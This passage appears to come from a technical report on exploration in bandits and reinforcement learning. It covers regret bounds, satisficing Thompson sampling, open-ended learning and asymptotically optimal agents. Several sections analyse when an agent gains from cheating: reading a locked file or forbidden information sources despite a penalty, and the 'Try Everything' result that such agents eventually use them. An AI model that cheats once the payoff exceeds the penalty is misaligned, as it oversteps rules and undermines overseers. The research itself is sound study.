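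According to Chakravorty and Mahajan, Gittins's theorem requires an arm to stay unchanged while the agent plays another. Otherwise the agent might have to revisit old arms to see how they have changed. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) adds that the theorem generally fails when there is a fixed final step or when discounting isn't geometric. In one of its examples, the index rule picks the second of two arms once that arm's expected reward exceeds about 0.082, while the optimal agent waits until it exceeds 0.116. But in its simulations with two arms and short lifetimes, the two strategies behaved almost identically.

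### Exploration without discounting

Many researchers leave out the discount factor and ask how an agent's losses grow over $T$ steps. They measure regret, the difference between what the agent earns and what it would have earned by playing the best arm from the start. Herbert Robbins introduced this measure in 1952, according to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017).

Without discounting, the loss from a permanent mistake grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$. If an agent has a 1% chance of settling on an arm whose reward is 0.1 lower per step, it expects to lose 1 over a thousand steps and 1,000 over a million. It can avoid this by testing more before it settles. The chance of being misled falls roughly exponentially with the number of tests, so the agent needs a number of tests proportional to $\log T$ to reduce that chance to about $1/T$.

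Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule can do with less, provided the rule has to work well whatever the arms turn out to be. More precisely, its regret must grow more slowly than any positive power of $T$ for every possible set of arms. Suppose that the best arm succeeds with probability $q$ and another arm with a lower probability $p$. For large $T$, the expected number of times the agent plays the worse arm is then at least about

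$$\frac{\ln T}{d(p,q)},\qquad d(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The quantity $d(p,q)$ measures how quickly results from the worse arm show that it isn't as good as the best one. If the two arms succeed 50% and 60% of the time, the formula gives about 340 plays of the worse arm in a thousand steps and 680 in a million. Running the agent for a thousand times as many steps only doubles the number of plays of the worse arm, so their share of all steps falls from about a third to less than 0.1%.

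The number of plays the worse arm needs depends much more on how similar the arms are. If the success rates are 50% and 90%, the worse arm needs only about 27 plays in a million steps. If they are 59% and 60%, it needs about 67,000, though each of those plays lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point.

Since $\log T$ grows without limit, Lai and Robbins's bound implies that an agent with no final step whose rule meets their condition must keep returning to every inferior arm forever, at longer and longer intervals. Such an agent never reaches satiation in the strict sense, even in an unchanging world with two arms. Rothschild's shop, by contrast, stops exploring because it discounts the future and can accept a fixed chance of a permanent mistake. So whether exploration ends can depend on how the designer scores the agent's performance, even when there is very little to learn.

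### When there are always more options

If the supply of arms is unlimited, exploration grows faster. Take the earlier search among unlimited options with qualities between 0 and 1, but let each trial use up one of the agent's $T$ steps instead of carrying a fee. An agent that tries $n$ arms loses about 1/2 on each trial compared with a perfect arm. The best of the $n$ arms falls short of 1 by about $1/n$ on average, and the agent bears this shortfall for the rest of its life. Its total loss is therefore roughly

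$$\frac{n}{2}+\frac{T}{n},$$

which is smallest when $n=\sqrt{2T}$. The agent should try about 45 arms if it lives for a thousand steps and about 1,400 if it lives for a million. A life a thousand times longer thus brings about 32 times as much exploration, compared with twice as much in Lai and Robbins's case.

Noise doesn't change this rate. In 1997, Donald Berry and colleagues studied an unlimited supply of yes-or-no arms, again with every success rate equally likely. They proved that every strategy has at least about $\sqrt{2T}$ expected failures over $T$ steps when $T$ is large, and they found strategies whose expected failures also grow as $\sqrt{T}$. One strategy drops each arm at its first failure until some arm succeeds about $\sqrt{T}$ times in a row, then keeps that arm for good. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, point out that dropping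 an arm after a single failure makes sense only under special assumptions, including an infinite supply of new arms.

If excellent arms are rarer, the agent has to search longer. When the chance that an arm comes within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the maximum is $\epsilon^2$ instead of $\epsilon$, the same kind of calculation shows that the number of trials grows as $T^{2/3}$, so it rises a hundredfold between a thousand steps and a million. The agent still spends a smaller share of its steps exploring as $T$ grows.

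### Does a longer task need more experience?

In a long task, an action can change the agent's situation and affect what it can do many steps later. Bandit models leave this out. The standard model that includes it is the Markov decision process, in which the environment has $S$ possible states and the agent chooses among $A$ actions in each state. The chosen action yields a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. The agent often gets many attempts at the task, called episodes, each lasting $H$ steps.

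Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked in 2018 whether a long task really requires more experience than a short one if both pay at most 1 in total. Earlier bounds suggested that it did, with the number of episodes growing as a power of the horizon. In 2020 Ruosong Wang, Simon Du, Lin Yang and Sham Kakade proved that the number need only grow with a power of $\log H$. Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Du then reduced the regret over $K$ episodes to about

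$$\sqrt{SAK},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as $K$ grows. This is the same rate as for a bandit with $S\times A$ arms.

Yuanzhi Li, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang removed the horizon from their bound altogether in 2021, but the bound grew exponentially with the number of states. A year later, Zhang, Ji and Du found an algorithm whose bound also does not depend on the horizon but grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

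Larger environments still take much longer to learn. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula above gives an average loss of 0.1 per episode after about 100,000 episodes with 100 states and 10 actions, and after about a million with 1,000 states. Lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because the agent may have to try every action in every state to find the few that matter.

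The results depend on capping an episode's total reward at 1, whatever its length, so that an error of 0.01 is always 1% of the possible reward. If each step could instead give a reward of up to 1, a loss of 10 would be 1% of the possible reward in a thousand-step task but only 0.001% in a million-step task. Keeping the loss to 10 in the longer task would therefore require a thousand times more precision. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so the agent would need about a million times as many.

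Dividing every reward by $H$ would not change what a reward-maximising agent chooses to do, but it changes a researcher's standard for when the agent knows enough. A longer horizon adds little or nothing to the number of episodes required if a designer is content with 99% of the achievable reward, but it adds a great deal if every lost unit of reward matters.

The theorems are also stated in whole episodes rather than steps. A hundred thousand episodes contain a thousand times as many actions if each lasts a million steps instead of a thousand. For an agent that gets only one attempt ($K=1$), the bound permits a loss of $\sqrt{SA}$, which is more than the whole reward, so it guarantees nothing. The results therefore have little bearing on an agent that runs a company for twenty years without a restart.

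The transition probabilities must also stay the same throughout the episode. If they can differ at every step, the agent effectively has to learn $H$ environments, and the number of episodes it needs grows with the horizon again.

### Aiming for a good-enough action

Thompson sampling is a common strategy that can fail because it looks for the very best action. At each step, the agent draws one possible version of the environment at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that version. This works well when there are only a few actions. But when there are infinitely many, with rewards between 0 and 1, there is always a better action than any the agent has tried. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) shows that the agent then never repeats an action. Its average reward stays at 0.5 per step forever,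 even if it finds an action with a reward of 0.999 on the first step.

Their remedy, satisficing Thompson sampling, adds a tolerance $\epsilon$. The agent again draws a possible environment and finds the best action in it. If any action it has already tried would come within $\epsilon$ of the best in that environment, it takes the earliest such action instead. In the example with unlimited arms, the agent tries new arms until it finds one whose reward is at least $1-\epsilon$, and then plays that arm forever.

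A good-enough arm also takes much less information to identify. Russo and Van Roy measure the information in an arm's identity. To single out the best of $K$ equally promising arms, the agent needs $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 20 for a million arms and grows without limit as the number of arms increases. The first arm within $\epsilon$ of the maximum requires only

$$\frac{-\epsilon\log_2\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

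bits even if the supply is infinite. This is about 4.7 bits for a tolerance of 0.1.

The discount factor determines how high the agent should aim. Finding an arm within $\epsilon$ of the maximum takes $1/\epsilon$ trials on average, and each costs about 1/2 compared with a perfect arm. The arm the agent keeps falls short by $\epsilon/2$ on average at every later step, which adds up to about $\epsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. The total loss is therefore about

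$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon}+\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

and it is smallest when $\epsilon=\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. This is the tolerance that Russo and colleagues use, and they prove that it keeps the expected discounted regret below $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. Ordinary Thompson sampling has a regret of $1/(2(1-\gamma))$.

| Discount factor | Tolerance | Average number of arms tried | Bits needed | Regret limit with tolerance | Regret of ordinary Thompson sampling |
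|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.7 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 100 | 8.1 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.999999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 11.4 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

The recommended tolerance is nearly optimal in this example. The optimum is $\sqrt{1-\gamma}/(1+\sqrt{1-\gamma})$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent tries 11 arms on average with the optimal tolerance and 10 with the recommended one. As before, the number of arms tried grows with the square root of the effective horizon. The number of bits grows far more slowly, by a little over three bits for every tenfold reduction in the tolerance.

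The method also helps when there are finitely many arms and the rewards are noisy. Russo and colleagues simulated 250 arms with success rates between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, averaging over 5,000 runs of 500 steps. In the early steps, the satisficing agent reduced its losses faster than ordinary Thompson sampling did, whether a pull revealed an arm's exact payoff or only success or failure.

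Knowledge that carries over from one option to another can shorten the search further. Russo and Van Roy describe a website that chooses among infinitely many advertisements. Each has a few known features, such as bright colours or a celebrity's picture, and an unknown quality of its own. The site can first learn which features attract customers and then look for a good advertisement among those with them. With ten yes-or-no features and a tolerance of 0.1, it needs at most 14.7 bits of information.

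A designer could also fix the tolerance instead of tying it to the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent in the example with unlimited arms would try ten arms on average, whatever the discount factor. It would then lose about 0.05 per step from then on. At a discount factor of 0.999999, that adds up to about 50,000, compared with a total loss of at most 1,000 at the tolerance Russo and colleagues recommend. An agent that maximises its return would not choose the fixed tolerance, so the designer would have to build it in.

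## Environments in which exploration never stops paying

In the models so far, a longer-lived agent usually explores more but spends a shrinking share of its steps exploring. This changes when useful knowledge never runs out and each new piece is worth at least as much as the last. The geometry student from the previous section faces these conditions if the teacher doesn't cap the payments.

### Guessing digits without a limit

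Arumugam and colleagues turn the student's game into a bandit. An action is a list of whole numbers of any length, and the agent tries to match the beginning of an unknown, endless sequence. If all $k$ numbers in its guess are right, it earns $\alpha^k$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. If any of them is wrong, it loses

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{\tau-1}\,\alpha^{k-1}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the average number of tries it takes to find the next number, and each new try succeeds with probability $1/\tau$. The agent can also guess nothing and earn 1.

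When $\alpha=2$ and $\tau=4$, the case the paper singles out, an agent that knows the first $k$ numbers can repeat them and earn $2^k$ at every step. It can also guess the next number, which earns $2^{k+1}$ if the guess is right and loses $2^k$ if it is wrong. With ten known numbers, the agent chooses between a certain 1,024 and a guess that earns 2,048 a quarter of the time and otherwise loses 1,024.

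An agent that always explores loses money. It makes three wrong guesses on average before each right one, so for each new number it loses $3\times 2^k$, wins back $2\times 2^k$, and ends up $2^k$ worse off. It never pauses to use what it has learned.

But an agent that stops exploring also does worse than it could. Finding one more number takes four steps on average, and over those steps the agent earns $5\times 2^k$ less than it would have by repeating the known sequence. From then on it earns $2^k$ more at every step, so it makes up the loss in five more steps, however many numbers it already knows.

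A discount factor ends the search for the next number only if it is below about 0.83. At 0.9, for example, repeating the known sequence forever is worth $10\times 2^k$, while finding one more number first is worth about $13\times 2^k$.

An agent's total return in this game can be infinite, so Arumugam and colleagues compare agents by which has the higher return up to step $T$ as $T$ grows. They prove that neither an agent that always explores nor one that ever stops exploring is optimal by this criterion.

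The agent therefore has to mix the two. The paper's third theorem states that, for every finite number of steps, there is a fixed probability of exploring that no other policy can beat. This can be true only if the other policies also explore at a constant rate, because an agent that knows which step is its last has no reason to explore on it.

Arumugam and colleagues conjecture that as the game gets longer, the best probability of exploiting approaches $(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+\tau)$. In the example this is one half, so the agent would explore half the time forever. They outline a possible proof but do not complete it, and the exact figure is doubtful. If the agent explores at each step with probability $q$, its expected per-step reward is $(1-5q/4)\,2^k$, and the expected value of $2^k$ grows by a factor of $1+q/4$ per step. In a long game this growth matters most, so the agent gets the highest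 average total by exploring nearly four fifths of the time, although a few very lucky runs account for most of that average. With either figure, the agent does not explore less as it learns more.

Any fixed penalty for cheating also eventually fails in this game. Suppose a locked file contains the next number. A search takes four steps on average, and over those steps an agent that has read the file earns $8\times 2^k$, while an honest one loses $2^k$. The file is therefore worth at least $9\times 2^k$, so a penalty of 1,000 no longer deters an agent that knows seven numbers.

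All of this depends on unlimited rewards. If the teacher stopped raising the prize at about a million, the agent would reach it with 20 numbers, after about 80 guesses on average, and would then repeat them forever. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that language models may face something like the unlimited game, because there may always be a better response to a user's prompt, and a cap on the reward assumes a known limit to human satisfaction. But the game also depends on each discovery doubling the reward and the next one taking no longer to find. If the gains from new responses shrank toward nothing while each experiment still meant giving up the same amount of reward, a discounting agent would eventually stop experimenting.

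### Counting the bits that help

Rewards can grow without the agent having to know more. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, therefore measure an agent's progress by the knowledge its rewards require. The bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward:

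$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\;\mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A).$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown environment, $A$ is the chosen action, and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is its average reward. The mutual information $I(\theta;A)$ measures how much the choice of action reveals about the environment. It is zero for an agent that acts the same way in every environment. "inf" means the lowest value that any way of choosing the action can reach or approach.

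Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards that require more and more knowledge. More exactly, the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over the first $T$ steps, must grow in proportion to $T$.

A bandit with finitely many arms is never open-ended. With 1,024 arms, for example, ten bits are enough to identify any arm, so no reward has a bit-equivalent above ten, however large it is. The agent may still learn far more than ten bits. If an arm's reward can be any number between 0 and 1 and there is no noise, one pull reveals infinitely many decimal places, but at most ten bits of that information can help the agent choose an arm.

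In a linear bandit, each option has a list of known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Even if there are infinitely many options, a finite list of features means there are finitely many weights to learn, and each further observation adds less precision. Zhu and Van Roy prove that with normally distributed noise, the agent's total information grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For ten independent weights and noise, all with a variance of 1, their bound is about 51 bits for a thousand steps and 100 for a million.

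The standard bandit with an unlimited supply of arms also fails the test. The arms are interchangeable until the agent tries them, and it can try at most $T$ of them in $T$ steps. Naming one of the tried arms takes at most $\log_2 T$ bits, which grows far more slowly than $T$.

Even the digit game is not open-ended by this definition. Knowing its first ten numbers takes about 32 bits and lets the agent earn 1,024. A tip that reveals the first 20 numbers with a probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise reveals nothing, carries only about 0.06 bits on average, but an agent that uses it can expect to earn about 1,050. Rarer tips about longer sequences can yield a higher expected reward with even less information. Any expected reward is therefore possible with arbitrarily little information, so every bit-equivalent is zero. Endless exploration can thus be worthwhile in an environment that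 is not open-ended.

### A bandit with endless switches

Zhu and Van Roy construct an open-ended environment they call the insatiable linear bandit. It amounts to an infinite row of switches, and at each step the agent chooses a finite number of them to turn on. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise.

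Each switch is therefore a copy of the unknown arm in this report's first example. Knowing whether to turn one on is again worth 0.083 per step on average, but now there is always another switch to learn. An agent that has learned $m$ of them can earn about $0.083m$ per step, which grows without limit as $m$ increases.

Higher rewards in this bandit always require more knowledge. Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of expected reward takes at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. An agent that learns which switches are good, one after another, needs about 7.6 bits per unit. An agent's average bit-equivalent can grow in proportion to $T$, the fastest growth the definition covers, but no faster.

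Standard methods fail here. Thompson sampling, for example, turns on every switch whose randomly drawn value is positive. About 16% of the infinitely many untried switches meet this condition, so the method would turn on infinitely many switches, each of which loses 1 on average. A designer can avoid this by restricting the agent to the first $M$ switches, but then $M$ bits are enough to specify any action, and the agent stops making progress.

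The method that succeeds divides time into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In each epoch, the agent runs Thompson sampling on a limited number of switches, set at a small fixed fraction of the epoch's length. Once the epochs are long enough, the number of switches also doubles from one epoch to the next. The agent's total reward then grows with the square of the number of steps. The proof requires a very small fraction, roughly one switch for every 20,000 steps, so it shows that such a learner is possible but doesn't provide a practical schedule.

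Arumugam and colleagues had already tried changing targets in a small experiment on finding the first two digits of π. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which guessed both digits at once, needed up to 90 steps. A version that targeted one digit and then the other needed at most 20.

Discounting may not stop the search among the switches. In the first example, pulling the unknown arm once was worthwhile at discount factors above about 0.923. Without noise, the same calculation applies to each new switch, however many the agent has already tested. An agent that can test one switch per step and has a discount factor above that threshold will therefore keep testing new switches forever.

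### When the rewards have a limit

Zhu and Van Roy also show that an environment can be open-ended even if its rewards are bounded. In their logistic variant, the agent earns $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. They analyse an agent that tests one new switch at each step, without noise, and keeps the good ones on. Its reward approaches 1, and the bit-equivalent of that reward grows in proportion to the number of steps.

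As the reward approaches 1, the agent needs more information, but each additional bit raises the reward by less. By the lower bound, the information required rises by about 6.6 bits each time the gap between the reward and 1 shrinks by a factor of ten. Those 6.6 bits raise the reward by 0.09 when it goes from 0.9 to 0.99, but by only 0.00009 when it goes from 0.9999 to 0.99999.

The previous section reported that an agent with a discount factor and bounded rewards eventually exploits. That seems to conflict with this result, partly because the two use different criteria. Open-endedness depends on how much useful information some agent could acquire, whether or not acquiring it is worthwhile. Suppose every test of a new switch carries a penalty of 0.001. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 then stops testing when its reward comes within about 0.0005 of the maximum, typically after roughly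 90 tests. The environment is still open-ended, but this agent no longer has any reason to learn more about it.

Without a fee, exploring still conflicts with exploiting, because testing a switch temporarily lowers the reward. But once the reward is close to 1, this loss shrinks at the same rate as the gain from testing. If the reward is $\delta$ below the maximum, a test loses about $3.5\delta$ on average and adds about $0.057\delta$ to every later step. An agent with a discount factor above about 0.984 therefore always gains by testing another switch. The argument about the geometry student still applies, since an agent that exploits once would go on exploiting, but this agent never exploits. Bounded rewards and discounting guarantee an end to exploration only if exploring causes a loss that does not vanish along with its benefits.

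Such an agent never reaches satiation, but it has less and less reason to break rules. When its reward is 0.9995 and its discount factor is 0.99, everything it could still learn is worth at most 0.05 in total, so a penalty above 0.05 would deter it from using any forbidden source. In the version with unlimited rewards, the value of the remaining information has no such cap.

Both insatiable bandits depend on a special structure, an endless supply of independent improvements that add up, each as easy to find as the last. Zhu and Van Roy define open-endedness only for bandits, where actions do not change the agent's situation, and leave environments that change over time to future work. A designer must also set their learner's sequence of targets in advance.

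### When information expires

An agent can have reason to keep exploring even a small environment if that environment keeps changing. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) use the term information durability for how much an observation made now reveals about later rewards. In a bandit that doesn't change, information never goes out of date, and the total an agent can learn is usually limited. If the environment keeps changing at random, there is always something new to learn, so the total can grow without limit.

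The example of the unknown arm shows both effects of change. Suppose the arm gets a new mean reward, drawn from the same distribution, after every 100 steps, and the agent knows this. When the arm never changed, one exploratory pull was enough for a million steps, but now the agent makes one in each period, or 10,000 in total. It explores most when the arm changes every 14 steps, the shortest period in which information lasts long enough to be worth getting. It then makes about 71,000 exploratory pulls. If the arm changes every 13 steps, the agent never tries it, because the result would expire before the agent could expect to recover the reward it gives up by pulling.

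Liu and colleagues give an extreme example in which information goes out of date almost immediately. At each step, an agent tosses one of two coins and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second lands either always heads or always tails, and at each step there is a 99% chance that it is replaced with a coin equally likely to be of either kind. One toss reveals which kind the second coin is, but it has usually been replaced by the next step. The best policy is to toss only the first coin, which earns 99 cents per step on average. Thompson sampling tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents per step on average.

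Their remedy, predictive sampling, takes durability into account. The agent samples a possible sequence of future rewards and uses it to estimate the reward it could get now. If an option changes quickly, its future rewards are little help in estimating its current one, so the estimate stays close to the average. In the example, the estimate for the second coin never rises above about 51 cents, and the agent always tosses the first. Liu and colleagues report that the method outperformed Thompson sampling in all the changing environments they simulated, though they also describe a special case in which it fails to respond to durability.

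A changing environment can therefore keep exploration worthwhile, but faster change does not always lead to more exploration. The agent also has to believe the environment may have changed. If it considers a change unlikely, it may stop checking and miss one.

### Learners that must try everything

A designer who wants to rule out such mistakes might want an agent that is asymptotically optimal. In every environment of a given class, the gap between such an agent's expected future return and the best possible one shrinks to zero over time. The broadest class researchers have studied this way contains all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. It includes worlds with permanent traps and worlds whose rules change on some distant date.

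Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* why this standard requires endless exploration. In his example, an agent can collect a small reward at every step or walk down a long path that may have a better reward at the end. The path might open at any time, and the agent can find out only by walking all the way. If it ever stops checking for good, it fails in any world where the path opens later. It therefore has to keep returning to the path, each time exploring for its full effective horizon.

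An agent can keep exploring forever while the share of its time spent exploring shrinks toward zero. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores about 7 times in the first thousand steps, 14 times in the first million, and infinitely often in an endless life. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea to design Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it considers exploratory expeditions of every length. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq's performance approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment. The proof assumes that Inq does not become more and more farsighted over time and that its initial uncertainty about the environment, measured as information, is finite.

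A year later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that any agent of this kind is eventually destroyed or incapacitated, unless its environment offers near-perfect rewards forever. The central step is a lemma they call "Try Everything". If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, then for any strategy that a computer could carry out and any number of steps, the agent will follow that strategy from that situation for that many steps infinitely often.

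Suppose the agent has tried something 50 times and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart from what it has observed. Because it never makes the 51st try, it remains far from optimal in that other environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

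Some of the things the agent tries may be fatal. Suppose it keeps getting opportunities to try a strategy that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it. Its probability of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. If these opportunities never stop, it makes infinitely many attempts and is certain to be destroyed eventually. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer do anything with a real chance of destroying itself. They note that the term would not suit a chess program, but that an advanced agent in the physical world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer take such risks.

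The theorem applies to any event, including a disaster that leaves the agent intact. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An agent that must try everything will therefore eventually try forbidden sources of information too, unless they become inaccessible first, regardless of their value to the agent or the penalty for using them.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must be unable to rule out any computable environment in advance, so the conclusion may not apply if a designer can safely exclude some of them. The environment must never restart. The No Heaven Assumption requires that the agent's expected return in the real environment not come arbitrarily close to the maximum, because an agent that could have nearly perfect rewards forever would have nothing left to look for. The three asymptotically optimal agents that the paper reviews, including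 Inq, try everything even when this assumption fails. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time. None of these results specifies when destruction would happen, so they do not show that it is likely within any particular period.

An agent can destroy its own prospects and still be asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. As Leike points out, all actions are equally bad once an agent is in a trap, so whatever it does there counts as optimal.

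By contrast, the Bayes-optimal agent, the clearest model of task-relative exploration, can stop exploring permanently. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1, and trying it once raises the agent's expected reward per step from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455 per step, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never tries again.

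If the change comes at step 150, this agent misses half the available reward from then on. More generally, Leike reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent eventually considers its current strategy good enough and further exploration not worth the expected return.

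Like Rothschild's shop, such an agent risks a permanent mistake when it stops exploring, and whether stopping is sensible depends on its beliefs. Leike shows that some priors, meaning the probabilities the agent starts with, can keep a Bayes-optimal agent from taking even one exploratory action, because the agent expects any departure from its current policy to end in disaster.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different compromise, an agent called Mentee that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more, and this probability falls to zero over time. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, which is a much weaker guarantee than optimality in every environment. The mentor does not have to be an expert, but the designer has to trust it not to cause the harm that reckless exploration might.

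## How much an agent must know to pursue many different goals

An agent that must eventually do well in every possible environment has to try everything. A designer could instead require only competence at many different goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that even this agent must have learned a world model, an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each next state. If a broad task requires knowledge of the whole environment, a task-relative agent with that task might have a reason to study nearly all of it.

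### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The theorem assumes finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent can also get from any state to any other, so no mistake can trap it permanently.

The simplest goals are to reach a given state or take a given action now, at the next step or eventually. A researcher can combine these into a sequence of subgoals and can let the agent choose between several sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault, and the robot must judge which is more likely to succeed.

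The agent doesn't have to be perfect. A failure rate of $\delta$ means that, on every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If the best agent would succeed half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 succeeds at least 40% of the time.

The proof uses either-or choices to measure what the agent has learned. Suppose a lever opens a hatch with probability $P=0.3$. A researcher sets a goal that requires the agent to press either a blue or a red button before pulling the lever ten times. The agent achieves the goal if it pressed blue and the hatch opens at most $k$ times, or if it pressed red and the hatch opens more than $k$ times.

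With $k=2$, the blue option succeeds with probability 0.38, so an optimal agent presses red. With $k=3$, the blue option succeeds with probability 0.65, so the agent switches to blue. The agent switches at the median number of openings, 3 out of 10, so the researcher can infer that $P$ is about 0.3 without pulling the lever herself. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from $k=2$ to $k=4$, because at $k=2$ and $k=3$ neither option is twice as likely to succeed as the other. From its choices, the researcher can infer only that $P$ is roughly between 0.2 and 0.4.

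More pulls give a more precise estimate. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the researcher recovers a full world model $\hat P$, with errors of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each pull adds two subgoals and the button adds one, so a goal with $N$ pulls has depth $2N+1$. For $P=0.5$ and a failure rate of zero, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 (25 pulls) and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001 (2,500 pulls). The formula gives a loose bound for an optimal agent. Such an agent switches within one opening of the expected number, so the error in the estimate is at most 0.04 at depth 51 and 0.0004 at depth 5,001.

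Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. A failure rate of 0.75 doubles the error bound, but making the goals about four times as deep brings the bound back to its original level.

For a rare event, the bound can be larger than the event's probability. If the hatch opens on only 1% of pulls, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02. Over 25 pulls the hatch will most likely stay shut, so an agent that believes it is permanently locked still makes the best choice every time. That belief leads to a wrong choice only when the goal involves at least 69 pulls.

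### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues also prove a contrasting theorem about myopic agents, whose goals all depend only on the result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probability. If two buttons open a door with the same probability, pressing either one is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so the agent's choices don't reveal the probability.

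Even a myopic agent sometimes has to learn. If one button works 90% of the time and the other 20%, the agent has to know which is better, and it may have to try both to find out. But it doesn't need to know how often each one works, and finding the better button usually takes far fewer trials than estimating either probability accurately.

A goal's depth also doesn't determine how long it takes to achieve. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a goal with a single subgoal may take a million steps. In the theorem's environment, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach every state, so it can achieve any goal that only requires reaching a state without learning anything. It needs knowledge when it has to choose between alternatives with different chances of success, or when time matters.

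### An experiment with agents of increasing competence

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on random sequences of 500 to 10,000 moves, with ten agents for each length. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its data and planned with them. The researchers then tried to recover the probabilities from each agent's choices alone.

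Agents trained on more data achieved deeper goals, and the researchers recovered more accurate models from them. The average error in the recovered models fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's success rate stayed, on average, within 4% of the best possible. When the researchers used goals up to depth 600, the error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of data and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. For the agents with 10,000 steps, increasing the maximum depth from 10 to 100 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but going to 600 reduced it only to 0.031. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models.

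Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of a failure rate below 1, yet the method still worked well on average. The experiment is weaker evidence that competent agents must have world models, because the researchers built a world model into these agents. The agents also never sought information, since every agent learned from random moves that it did not choose.

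### Less demanding versions of the theorem

The original proof requires an agent that never randomises and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. For randomising agents, the new proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between two options always has at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also weaker for randomising agents. At depth 51 with $P=0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.4, it is about 0.28, compared with 0.13 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

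The extension to partly observed environments holds only if the researcher defines success by the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Under that definition, the extension covers even an agent that sees nothing, because the agent can make its either-or choice and then move at random until it happens to complete the required pulls. If success instead depends only on what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probability. Cifuentes adds that the result may also fail if the agent loses reward for taking longer.

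He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals allow every order of successes and failures, so the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of pulls, while his goals have only two alternatives, such as one success or a run of failures. If the hatch opens with probability 0.2, an optimal agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on eight failures in a row. Those two choices alone place the probability between about 0.188 and 0.204. Different goals would be needed to reveal a different probability, so the agent must still be competent across the whole family.

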